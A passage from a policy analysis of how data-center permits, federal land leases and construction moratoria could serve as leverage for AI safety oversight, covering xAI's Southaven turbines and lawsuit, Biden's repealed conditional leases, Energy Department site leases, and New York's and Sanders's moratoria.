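The turbines did not all run all the time. Thermal images from October 31, 2025, showed at least nine of the first eighteen operating. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the full set had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, comparable to the largest power plants in Mississippi.

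The exemption did not limit the number of turbines. Rozier (2026) found in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that xAI had added turbines without telling the state beforehand, and that the department did not think xAI had to. When Rozier asked in May whether there was a maximum, the department said it was "evaluating the situation". The NAACP's lawsuit covered only 27 turbines, although the state's list shows that 37 had arrived by then. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported a higher count from regulators' emails in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. When an agency exempts a plant from permits, it also gives up the application in which the owner would have described what it planned to build.

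### What an air permit examines

An air permit is normally an early and demanding approval. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs one before it starts building any plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant. The applicant states how much the plant will emit and uses a computer model to show that this will not push pollution in the surrounding air above federal health standards. The regulator then works out the lowest emissions the plant could achieve with the best available controls, taking cost into account, and makes that the permit's limit. The public can comment before the decision. Large sources of toxic chemicals such as formaldehyde must meet further requirements.

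A developer that generates its own power can skip the grid queue, which in central Ohio stretches into the 2030s. It needs a gas supply, turbines and an air permit, none of which concerns what the electricity is for. The decision therefore passes to officials whose expertise is in air pollution. Turbines are scarce, though, and *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that xAI has resorted to installing eight refurbished jet engines.

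xAI did go through this process for the permanent plant at Southaven. It took about seven months and ended in March 2026 with a permit for 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 MW, which the state's permit board approved unanimously. Nobody at the public hearing in February had spoken in favor. The permit caps nitrogen oxides at 423 tons a year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines, with only 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons in a year of continuous use. Per megawatt, that is roughly ten times the permitted amount, so the permit requirement would have made a large practical difference.

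### The case for the turbines and the case against

xAI's strongest argument is that it asked the responsible agency first and received written permission. It also went beyond what the exemption required. Fourteen of the turbines have catalytic equipment that, according to the manufacturer, can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. In a statement that Rozier quoted, the company said it was spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter turbines, and added: "We care deeply about being good neighbors".

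State officials wanted the investment. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, asked the court to protect "vital state and national interests", according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) puts the value of the Southaven data center at $20 billion. In Memphis, Mayor Young supported the first site for its tax revenue, and the city set aside a quarter of xAI's property taxes for neighborhoods within five miles. Harress's *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (2026) puts the expected number of jobs at 100 for six data centers, which is small for projects of this size.

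Residents of Southaven object mainly to the noise and the exhaust. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake and that the family could not afford to move. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile away wears earplugs at night. Nine schools are within three miles of the plant, and air monitors in the area were already recording more ozone than the federal standard allows.

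SELC, which represents the NAACP together with the environmental law firm Earthjustice, argues that Mississippi had no power to grant the exemption. Federal rules define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a trailer. The state's air rules list fifteen exemptions, and none exempts equipment for being temporary. The turbines are also hard to think of as mobile. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The NAACP points out that xAI laid concrete pads to support them.

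The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took much the same view in January 2026, when it issued new rules for turbines. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the agency "confirmed" that large gas turbines like xAI's need construction and air permits. Mississippi kept its exemption anyway, and 42 of the 69 turbines arrived after the EPA issued its rules.

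### The lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when the government does not. The NAACP filed such a suit on April 14, 2026, and in May it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. On June 15 the Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good. It argued that nobody else may enforce the Act against a plant if the federal government chooses not to. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* notes that the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit to have it dismissed in favor of a private defendant. The NAACP's case relied on the EPA's own reading of the law, but in July the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the request to dismiss it, as Kanu and Wittenberg reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026).

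Mississippi also settled with the company. In the order of July 30, the state agreed that xAI's subsidiary had broken no state permit rules and imposed no fine. The subsidiary agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines, to report every two weeks on those it had switched off, and to retire all the temporary ones by July 14, 2027. It had to remove most of them within the original twelve months, but because the permanent turbines were late, the state let 13 stay until the end of 2026, up to five months past their deadline.

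All 13 covered by that extension were among the 14 with the best pollution controls, and the state made the dirtier ones leave on time. This suggests that the regulator was not simply giving way to a plant that was already running. SuperTalk Mississippi reported that the first 11 had shut down by the end of August, as the order required.

On October 20, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but refused to let it end the suit. The government responded with its own claim against the NAACP, again seeking a declaration that it could stop the case, as Moltzen reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air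 plan, which removes the basis of the exemption.

By late November she had not decided whether xAI was liable or what it should pay, and no order had stopped the turbines. The court had planned to hear the NAACP's request for such an order on August 24 but postponed the hearing, according to the investment site Webull. Under the state's schedule, up to 58 temporary turbines could still run at the beginning of December 2026. Residents had filed a separate suit over the noise, and xAI and SpaceX were trying to have parts of it thrown out.

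At Shoreham, delay hurt the owner, whose finished reactor stood idle. By contrast, xAI's turbines ran throughout the dispute, and 32 of them arrived after the NAACP sued. If the case lasts beyond July 2027, the judge may have no temporary turbines left to shut down. The side that has to act to change the situation is at a disadvantage, and the four-day exemption put xAI's neighbors in that position instead of the company.

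The case also depended on private plaintiffs. Mississippi thought xAI had done nothing wrong, and the federal government took the company's side. If only governments could enforce the Clean Air Act, nobody would have brought the permit question to court. An AI safety law could include a similar right to sue, but plaintiffs would find it harder to use. Judge Brown wrote that citizens who bring such suits seek penalties "that redress harm to themselves". People who breathe a plant's exhaust can show such harm, but before an accident, few people could show that an untested model had harmed them.

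### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty for running without an air permit is $124,426 a day for each violation. To compare this with the value of an earlier start, take the 27 turbines in the NAACP's complaint, with their 495 MW. The estimate from Phillips-Robins and colleagues was $543 million for a year's delay at 100 MW. The energy data firm Cleanview, which Gaffney cites, puts an AI data center's revenue at $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. Scaled to 495 MW, the figures are:

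| | Amount per day |
|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, one violation | $0.12 million |
| Maximum penalty, if each turbine were a separate violation | $3.4 million |
| Value of starting a day sooner, from Phillips-Robins and colleagues | about $7.4 million |
| Revenue, from Cleanview | $13.6 million to $16.3 million |

On these figures, the penalty for one violation is less than 2 percent of what the company gains by starting early. The company comes out ahead even under the harshest way of counting. The permanent plant's permit took about seven months. Over that period, the penalty for one violation would reach about $26 million, while getting 400 MW from the first eighteen turbines that much sooner would be worth roughly $1.3 billion. If only half of the turbines were needed at any time, the gain would still be more than $600 million.

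These comparisons are rough. Cleanview's figure is revenue before costs, and xAI may have earned less than the market rents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed. The court may also find no violation. If it finds one, it can consider how much the company gained, but it cannot set a penalty above the daily maximum.

The fine is therefore too small to deter a frontier developer. An order to switch off the turbines would cost the developer far more, so the NAACP's request for one matters more than the penalties. An AI safety law with fixed daily fines would have the same weakness unless the fines rose with the size of the data center or the regulator could stop the work quickly.

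### Grok's part in the dispute

The permit decisions in Memphis and Mississippi concerned air pollution, and neither regulator appears to have considered what Grok could do. The Mississippi order describes the plant's customers only as "advanced computing facilities". The NAACP's complaint mentions Grok as the product the electricity supports, but all three of its legal claims are about emissions.

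The Pentagon was the only agency that discussed the model, and it cited Grok as a reason to keep the power plant running. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told the court in June 2026 that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports his warning that closing the plant would leave xAI with less capacity to train future versions. xAI later tried to pause the case by telling an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

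Justice Douglas had predicted this kind of pressure in the Fermi 1 case, but he expected it to come from the money invested in a plant. Here it came from a customer, the Pentagon, which had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, about when the first turbines arrived in Southaven. Within a year, officials were describing the service as too important to interrupt. Judge Brown still let the suit continue, so this pressure has not yet decided the case. It could be stronger in a dispute over a dangerous model, because the military would be relying on the model itself.

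The permits had little effect on when xAI released its Grok models. xAI released Grok 3, trained at Colossus 1, on February 17, 2025, when the turbines there had no permit. Grok 4 followed on July 9, a week after the county issued one, so xAI must have done most of the training before it had the permit. Grok 4.1 came out on November 17, while eighteen turbines stood in Southaven under the exemption. If the health department had insisted on a permit before the first turbine started, it would probably have delayed Grok 3, but the delay would have been a side effect, and nobody would have examined the model.

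xAI published no safety report with Grok 4 and added one only in August 2025. It would be easy to connect this with the company's haste over its turbines, and the same managers may well have been impatient about both. But nothing in the permit files or the lawsuit shows that xAI tested its models less because of what it had spent on construction. Competition with other developers would explain a hurried release just as well.

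## Federal land: Biden's conditional leases and their repeal

The agencies that let xAI run its turbines had no say over the models trained with that electricity. In January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed an order that would have linked permits to oversight of models. Executive Order 14141 offered developers federal land and quick permits for frontier data centers if they accepted conditions on security, model evaluation and clean power. President Trump revoked it six months later, before the Department of Energy had invited anyone to apply.

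### The definition and the timetable

The executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) defines a frontier AI data center as one capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art, either in performance or in the compute used to develop it. Executive Order 14110 had used fixed numbers, such as 10²⁶ operations, which become outdated as training runs grow. The newer definition adjusts as the technology advances, but it is harder to apply because officials have to judge whether an unbuilt site will be able to compete with models that don't exist yet.

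The timetable was fast for a project of this size:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The Departments of Defense and Energy each name at least three sites, if possible |
| March 31, 2025 | They invite proposals, for at most 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | They announce the winners and a framework for the leases |
| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Construction begins |
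| December 31, 2027 | The sites run at full capacity |

The last three dates were goals. The order also directed the two departments to ask applicants what frontier training they planned at the site. Neither the air permits in Memphis and Southaven nor the grid rules in Texas and Ohio required that information.

### What leaseholders would have accepted

An executive order binds federal agencies, so these conditions would have applied to a company only through its lease. Section 4(g) lists sixteen criteria for choosing among applicants, and section 4(h) lists ten terms for the departments to write into the leases. An applicant that does badly on one criterion can still win on the others, but a leaseholder has to comply with every term.

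| Subject | What the order asked for | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for protecting the site, its equipment and its model weights from hackers, intruders and compromised suppliers | Lease term, with later regulations and penalties to protect the hardware |
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, a part of the Commerce Department, on evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site | Lease term, but with no test to pass |
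| Clean power | Obtain enough new clean generation to match the site's electricity use hour by hour | Lease term |
| Labor | Plan for high standards, such as prevailing wages, apprenticeships and a union agreement | Selection criterion only |

Leaseholders would also have paid all the costs, including market rent and eventual demolition. They would have disclosed their investors and excluded any that the government considered a security risk. Other terms covered government access to the models for national security, spare computing capacity for startups, and American-made chips.

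The departments had to include the lease terms only as far as their legal powers allowed and the terms were consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A reluctant official could have used that wording to drop almost any of the terms.

The evaluation term mattered most for safety oversight, but it was weak. The memorandum was meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of a model's risks. The order did not let the institute delay a release, and it set no penalty for a company that signed and then cooperated poorly. The clean-power term was much more exact, since an inspector could check it against electricity meters.

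The evaluation term also applied only to companies that owned or operated the data center under a contract with the government. A developer that rented computers from such a company would not have had to sign. But the term covered every model at the site, including those trained elsewhere, and the institute could have changed its tests as models changed. A combined license for AI would lack that flexibility because its tests would be written years in advance.

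### How a conditional lease differs from a ban

Unlike a ban, Biden's order left developers free to build elsewhere if they disliked the terms. Each could weigh the cost of the conditions against the value of starting earlier. If Phillips-Robins and colleagues are right that a year's delay costs an owner more than a doubling of electricity prices, many would accept expensive conditions as long as meeting them did not cause long delays.

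Developers would also have agreed to the terms before spending the money, so they could not have complained of hold-up, as the owner of a finished plant can when officials raise their demands. Officials would not have had to invent conditions for a facility that was already built, the situation Justice Douglas feared in the Fermi 1 case. As a landlord, the government also has more freedom than a utility, which has to treat similar customers alike. It can choose its tenants and negotiate over matters unrelated to the land.

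The agreement would be difficult to enforce if a tenant later broke it. The government's strongest remedy would be to end the lease, but evicting a company with $30 billion of chips on the site would be about as drastic as refusing to license a finished reactor. Officials would be reluctant to do it over an incomplete evaluation. They could use smaller penalties more readily, but the order provided for those only in its planned rules on hardware security.

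### The repeal and what replaced it

Executive Order 14318, signed on July 23, 2025, revoked Biden's order in a single sentence. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in Biden's order (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). The repeal also removed the security and evaluation terms, which concerned neither DEI nor climate.

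The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers much more help and asks for almost nothing in return. A project can qualify by adding more than 100 MW of demand, or on the size of the investment alone if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The help could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Agencies were to exempt more projects from environmental review, and the order presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger such a review.

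The Departments of Energy and the Interior were to offer sites, and the Department of Defense was to lease spare land on its bases, "subject to security and force protection considerations". That phrase concerns the safety of the bases. The order contains no terms on model evaluation, clean power or labor.

The order makes Biden's conditional leases harder to revive because it told the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits on "Federal and non-Federal lands". If developers can get faster permits on private land without any conditions, the government has less to offer them in return for accepting conditions.

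### The Energy Department's solicitations

The Department of Energy published its first invitation, for land at Idaho National Laboratory, on September 8, 2025. By the end of October it had invited proposals for three more former or current nuclear sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. According to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a comparison of the four by the law firm Perkins Coie, the developer builds, operates and eventually dismantles everything, and takes the land "as is, where is". It must also bring new sources of power, directly or through a partner.

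The rule that developers bear the costs therefore survived, but the duty to use clean power became a preference. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Idaho invitation favored projects with new nuclear power but did not require it. It also lists secure computing among the department's objectives and says that applicants could offer the government computing capacity. Neither law firm's summary mentions labor standards or model evaluation. The department could still add such terms, because it negotiates each lease after choosing a developer and Trump's order does not forbid them.

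### What the government has leased so far

The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, that was not among those four sites. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land there for a data center campus to an affiliate of SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. A total of 10 GW is planned across the federal land and private land nearby. According to an April notice, the department's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026), the company had leased about 189 acres, with more to follow in phases.

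As part of the deal, SB Energy promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for a faster cleanup of the contaminated site, give $40 million to nearby communities, and reduce its power use or support the grid in emergencies. The department's fact sheet contains no promise about AI models, although the Permitting Council (2026), a federal body that coordinates permits for big projects, calls the campus "a frontier training AI data center". Most of the campus's electricity will come from 9.2 GW of new gas plants, which Biden's clean-power term would have ruled out unless they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

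OpenAI plans to rent about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years (Forster 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). SB Energy will build, own and operate the buildings. Biden's evaluation term worked badly for this kind of arrangement. It would have required SB Energy to sign the memorandum but might not have required OpenAI to, even though OpenAI will know far more about the models.

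The other sites are further behind. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names Brookfield, which may also finish the V.C. Summer reactors, as the developer of a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah. The companies expect to invest more than $100 billion and to finish in 2031. At Savannah River, the department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), chose the contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center but has not made a final award. According to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, the department has turned down the Oak Ridge proposals for now to concentrate on the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

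The first 800 MW at Portsmouth should be ready in 2028, later than Biden's target of full operation by the end of 2027. Dropping the conditions has therefore not yet produced a site scheduled to open sooner than Biden planned. But his dates were optimistic, and his leaseholders might have missed them by years while waiting for clean power.

### Special Compute Zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on speeding up technology and construction, proposed a different version of the bargain in early 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 GW, about five times the power of the largest known site today. It would help finance new power plants and speed up permits, partly by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. In return,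 developers would commit to protecting their models from theft by foreign governments.

IFP thinks developers won't do this on their own because they are racing each other. A company that spends enough time and money to keep out China's best hackers may fall behind one that doesn't, so each underinvests in security, even though the public would suffer from a theft. If, for example, strong security delays a developer by three months but a zone gets its data center running a year sooner, the developer that accepts the security rules comes out nine months ahead. If the zone saved only two months, the developer would do better to refuse.

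The think tank also explains that energy is a good thing to trade because getting power quickly matters far more to a developer than getting it cheaply. It estimates that a data center's capital cost is about $45,000 per H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity costs only about 5 percent of that.

IFP found three faults in Biden's order: it had no full plan for faster permits, it required clean power when gas was quicker to build, and its security rules were too weak to stop a capable government. (Gas has its own delays, since IFP also notes that the largest turbine manufacturer was reportedly sold out beyond 2030.) Trump's order partly fixed the first two faults, but it didn't include the stronger security rules that IFP had wanted in exchange for that help.

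The proposal is about security, which is only part of what safety oversight needs. Preventing theft does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model itself. A zone could also require independent evaluation. IFP's reasoning about racing companies would apply there too, since a developer that stops to test its models also risks falling behind.

### AI Now's conditions for federal land

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, would prefer a ban on data centers on public land. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* sets out what Congress should require if there is no ban. Public research institutions would own and operate the data centers, which could not support weapons research, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. The data centers would have to run on renewable energy at every hour, with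 no gas, nuclear power or diesel backup. They would also make payments in place of local taxes and report to a federal agency every month. A project that used local water or regional power lines would need state and local approval, and communities could refuse it.

This arrangement offers private developers nothing, so it is hardly a bargain. A company such as OpenAI could not own a data center on federal land or rent one for commercial training. The conditions restrict what researchers may use the computers for but don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

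One advantage of the proposal over Biden's order is that a new president could not cancel it alone, because it would be an act of Congress. AI Now points out that the Constitution gives Congress full power over federal land, including the power to make projects there obey state and local rules. Congress has already done this for air pollution rules. Signed leases would also have given Biden's terms some protection, because a lease is a contract, but his departments had no time to sign any.

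### The private land next door

The obvious objection to both proposals is that developers can build on private land, as most do. For example, in *Portsmouth Data Center*, its application to the Permitting Council, SB Energy placed the whole 10 GW complex on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the federal site and said it was not asking the Department of Energy for any permitting help. In June 2026, a spokesperson told WOUB, an Ohio public broadcaster, that the company would build on both private and federal land but had not decided how much would go on each. *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), a page on the Permitting Dashboard, a federal website that tracks reviews, now describes two data center buildings on about 1,300 private acres, nearly seven times the area of the first federal lease.

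If the lease had included a condition about models, SB Energy could have avoided it by training them across the boundary. AI Now's conditions would fail for frontier AI in the same way. They might keep private data centers off public land, as intended, but developers would build elsewhere.

Special Compute Zones work better because they don't depend on who owns the land. IFP suggests federal land as one option, along with sites near existing nuclear plants or coal plants that are about to close. It would attach its conditions to permits and financing, and the Portsmouth project needed both even on private land. The project requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill streams and wetlands, and a wildlife review because rare bats may live there. The Department of Commerce arranged funding for the project's gas plants through a trade agreement with Japan. The Permitting Council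 put the site on its fast track, but the remaining reviews should still take until late January 2027, eight months after SB Energy applied to the Corps.

The Corps could not refuse a wetlands permit because of an AI model, for the same reason that a grid regulator could not refuse a connection. But fast-track status and public financing are favors, and the government can more easily attach conditions to those, with new legislation if necessary. It currently grants them without such conditions. Adding them would not affect developers that can build quickly without federal help. xAI, which says it built Colossus 1 in about four months, would have had little reason to accept an evaluation agreement to save time.

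Federal land without utilities is often of limited value to data center developers. At its Idaho site, the Department of Energy offered no electricity, water rights or fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Paducah is more attractive because it has all three nearby. Another benefit of federal land is that public projects there are generally exempt from local zoning. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), in the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest, describes the administration's program as partly an attempt to overcome local opposition. As more counties refuse data centers, federal sites become more valuable to developers, and the government could ask for more in return.

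### Whether the economy depends on the buildout

A government might hesitate to impose conditions on data centers if it thought the economy depended on them. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

The first figure, about $100 billion, is small compared with the roughly 2 percent of GDP that the biggest technology companies are spending on data centers in 2026, because most of that spending pays for imports. If new safety conditions delayed a tenth of the buildout and reduced its contribution in proportion, the direct loss would be about $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP. The country can afford that, so the size of the buildout is a poor reason for a national government to give up on conditions.

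The other half of Furman's estimate may influence politicians more. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so they could fall the day a president announced strict conditions, long before any construction stopped, and voters with retirement savings would notice. The loss would be much larger if the conditions made investors doubt the whole boom.

Dependence is easier to see at individual sites. The Department of Energy is counting on SB Energy to pay for a faster cleanup at Portsmouth and would lose that money if it drove the company away. It also promotes the data centers it leases land to, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it licensed. In Kentucky, Representative Andy Barr said he had personally lobbied the energy secretary for the Paducah project, which should bring 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. One very large project in their district matters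 much more to politicians like Barr than a tenth of a percent of national GDP.

None of this shows that economic dependence caused the repeal. Trump's order gave other reasons, mainly technological dominance and lighter regulation, and he signed it when much less of the money had been spent. In June 2026, after the boom had grown, the same administration asked developers for early access to their new models. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". If the gains become large, officials would have a much stronger economic reason than they have now not to stop a model, because doing so would interrupt the work of every business that relies on it.

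## Construction moratoria: New York and the Sanders bill

Biden's leases would have given developers land and faster permits in return for safety terms. Under a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits or construction, the government instead withholds something developers need until it gets what it wants. New York has had a statewide moratorium since July 2026 to protect its grid, environment and residents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national one, partly to get a law on dangerous AI passed.

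### New York's order and the unsigned bill

New York's legislature passed its own moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, 2026 (French, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, but on July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. One of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

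| | Governor's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| What stops | Discretionary permits from the state's environmental department | Any new permit from the same department |
| How long | Until the state finishes an environmental study, with no deadline | One year |
| Projects that can continue | Those with a complete application before July 14 | Those that have started construction when the moratorium takes effect |
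| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed but not signed |

Discretionary permits are those that officials can refuse or attach conditions to, such as some permits for air pollution or work in wetlands. Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order also does not affect local permits, so a large data center that needs no discretionary state permits can still go ahead.

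The two measures treat sunk investment differently. The bill would let a developer continue if it had poured its foundations but not completed its application for an air permit, and would stop one that had completed its application but built nothing. The order does the reverse. The bill therefore protects money already spent, as Ohio did when it let data centers with signed contracts keep their old terms. The order does not, which may leave it open to legal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists among the unsettled questions whether developers with substantial investments have "vested rights" that the governor cannot suspend.

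Hochul has said the study should take about a year. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, welcomed a pause that lasts until the study is finished. The New York State Senate's bill, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), gives officials 18 months to finish their environmental report but halts permits for only 12. If both periods started together, permits could resume six months before the report was due.

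The order's study covers energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the bill's report would add land use, electronic waste and public subsidies. Neither would examine AI models. A letter from a coalition organized by Food & Water Watch (2026), urging Hochul to sign the bill, opened with utility bills, grid reliability, pollution, water, land and noise. New York deals with dangerous models through a separate law, the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reported the governor's announcement of safety and incident-reporting rules in September. A developer's duties under the RAISE Act do not depend on whether it has a permit to build in the state.

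New York is nevertheless using the permits to bargain for money and electricity. The order tells officials to consider making data centers pay in advance for grid upgrades, support new clean power and contribute to an insurance pool. It also tells the state's development agency to advise towns on what to ask of developers, such as local hiring or a community fund. Since delay is so expensive, many developers would probably agree to much of this.

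The state has less hold over the industry than it appears to. The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting for a grid connection, but Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would build and equip about a quarter of a gigawatt. Even if the $10 billion covers only land and buildings, it would pay for less than one gigawatt. Much of the queue may be as speculative as Ohio's was. The largest frontier sites are also in other states, such as Indiana, Texas and Tennessee.

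In early December, the bill was still on its way to the governor's desk and its supporters were rallying for it, according to Dalban's (2026) *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. Hochul had just won another four-year term, so she had less to fear from a veto. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted in July that she would probably veto the bill by the end of the year. A veto would leave a moratorium that she or a later governor could end with one signature, as Trump ended Biden's program.

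### Bans in other states and towns

By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Sanders's office had counted more than 100 in March, and Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 at the end of June. The three counts may use different definitions, but that would not explain so large an increase. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, found at least 26 local measures passed or proposed in California alone between June and October.

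*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) explains that most of these moratoria are pauses that give officials time to write rules for data centers. They have stopped little so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, about 6 percent of the 38 GW that the industry expects to open in 2027. That figure probably understates the effect, since it can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. But most of these places may never have had a large project to stop.

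A county may also be unable to afford a moratorium. Hill County, south of Dallas, passed the first one in Texas in May 2026. The Texas Tribune reported that a developer sued for $100 million in damages and that the county rescinded the measure a month later. Hood County, also in Texas, had twice voted against a moratorium after a state senator warned that it had no legal authority to impose one. These counties had much less leverage than Suffolk County had against the owner of Shoreham, because no federal rule required their cooperation.

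States have been slower to act. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July, but only Maine's and New York's reached the governor. In April, Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed an 18-month halt on large projects, as Casper (2026) reported in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*. The proposals' size thresholds range from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) notes that most apply only to new construction. Wisconsin's would prohibit the operation of existing data centers and is the only one of these that would directly interrupt models already in use.

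### Whether projects move elsewhere

A state ban does nothing about a dangerous model if it only moves the project to another state. Developers do consider relocating. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) advises companies to review whether their plans, including facility locations, need to change. Jim Holcomb, a Hill County commissioner, complained that developers had found a "sweet spot" in Texas because it had few regulations and little enforcement, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

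But Holcomb was describing why developers like Texas, and he spoke two months before New York's order. Nobody appears to have documented a project that left one state for another because of a ban. Such moves would be hard to detect, because developers often apply in several places at once and rarely explain why they chose one. It is also early, since a project that left New York in July would still be looking for land, power and permits in December.

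The places developers might move to are also becoming less welcoming. Less than three weeks after Hochul's order, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility commission and grid operator to audit every data center seeking a connection. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) says no project could move forward until the audit was finished. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whom Long and Webb interviewed, said that if a state as large as New York could pause permits, developers had to assume it could happen anywhere. A national moratorium would leave developers no other state to move to.

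### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The Senate version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers any site above 20 MW that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its equipment with liquid. This second test should separate AI sites from ordinary ones fairly well, because AI racks draw much more power. An inspector could also apply it by examining the equipment, without knowing what the site's customers do there.

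From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue the construction or upgrading of such a site. Unlike New York's two measures, it has no exemption for projects already under way. The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
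- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They provide union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

One of the new laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

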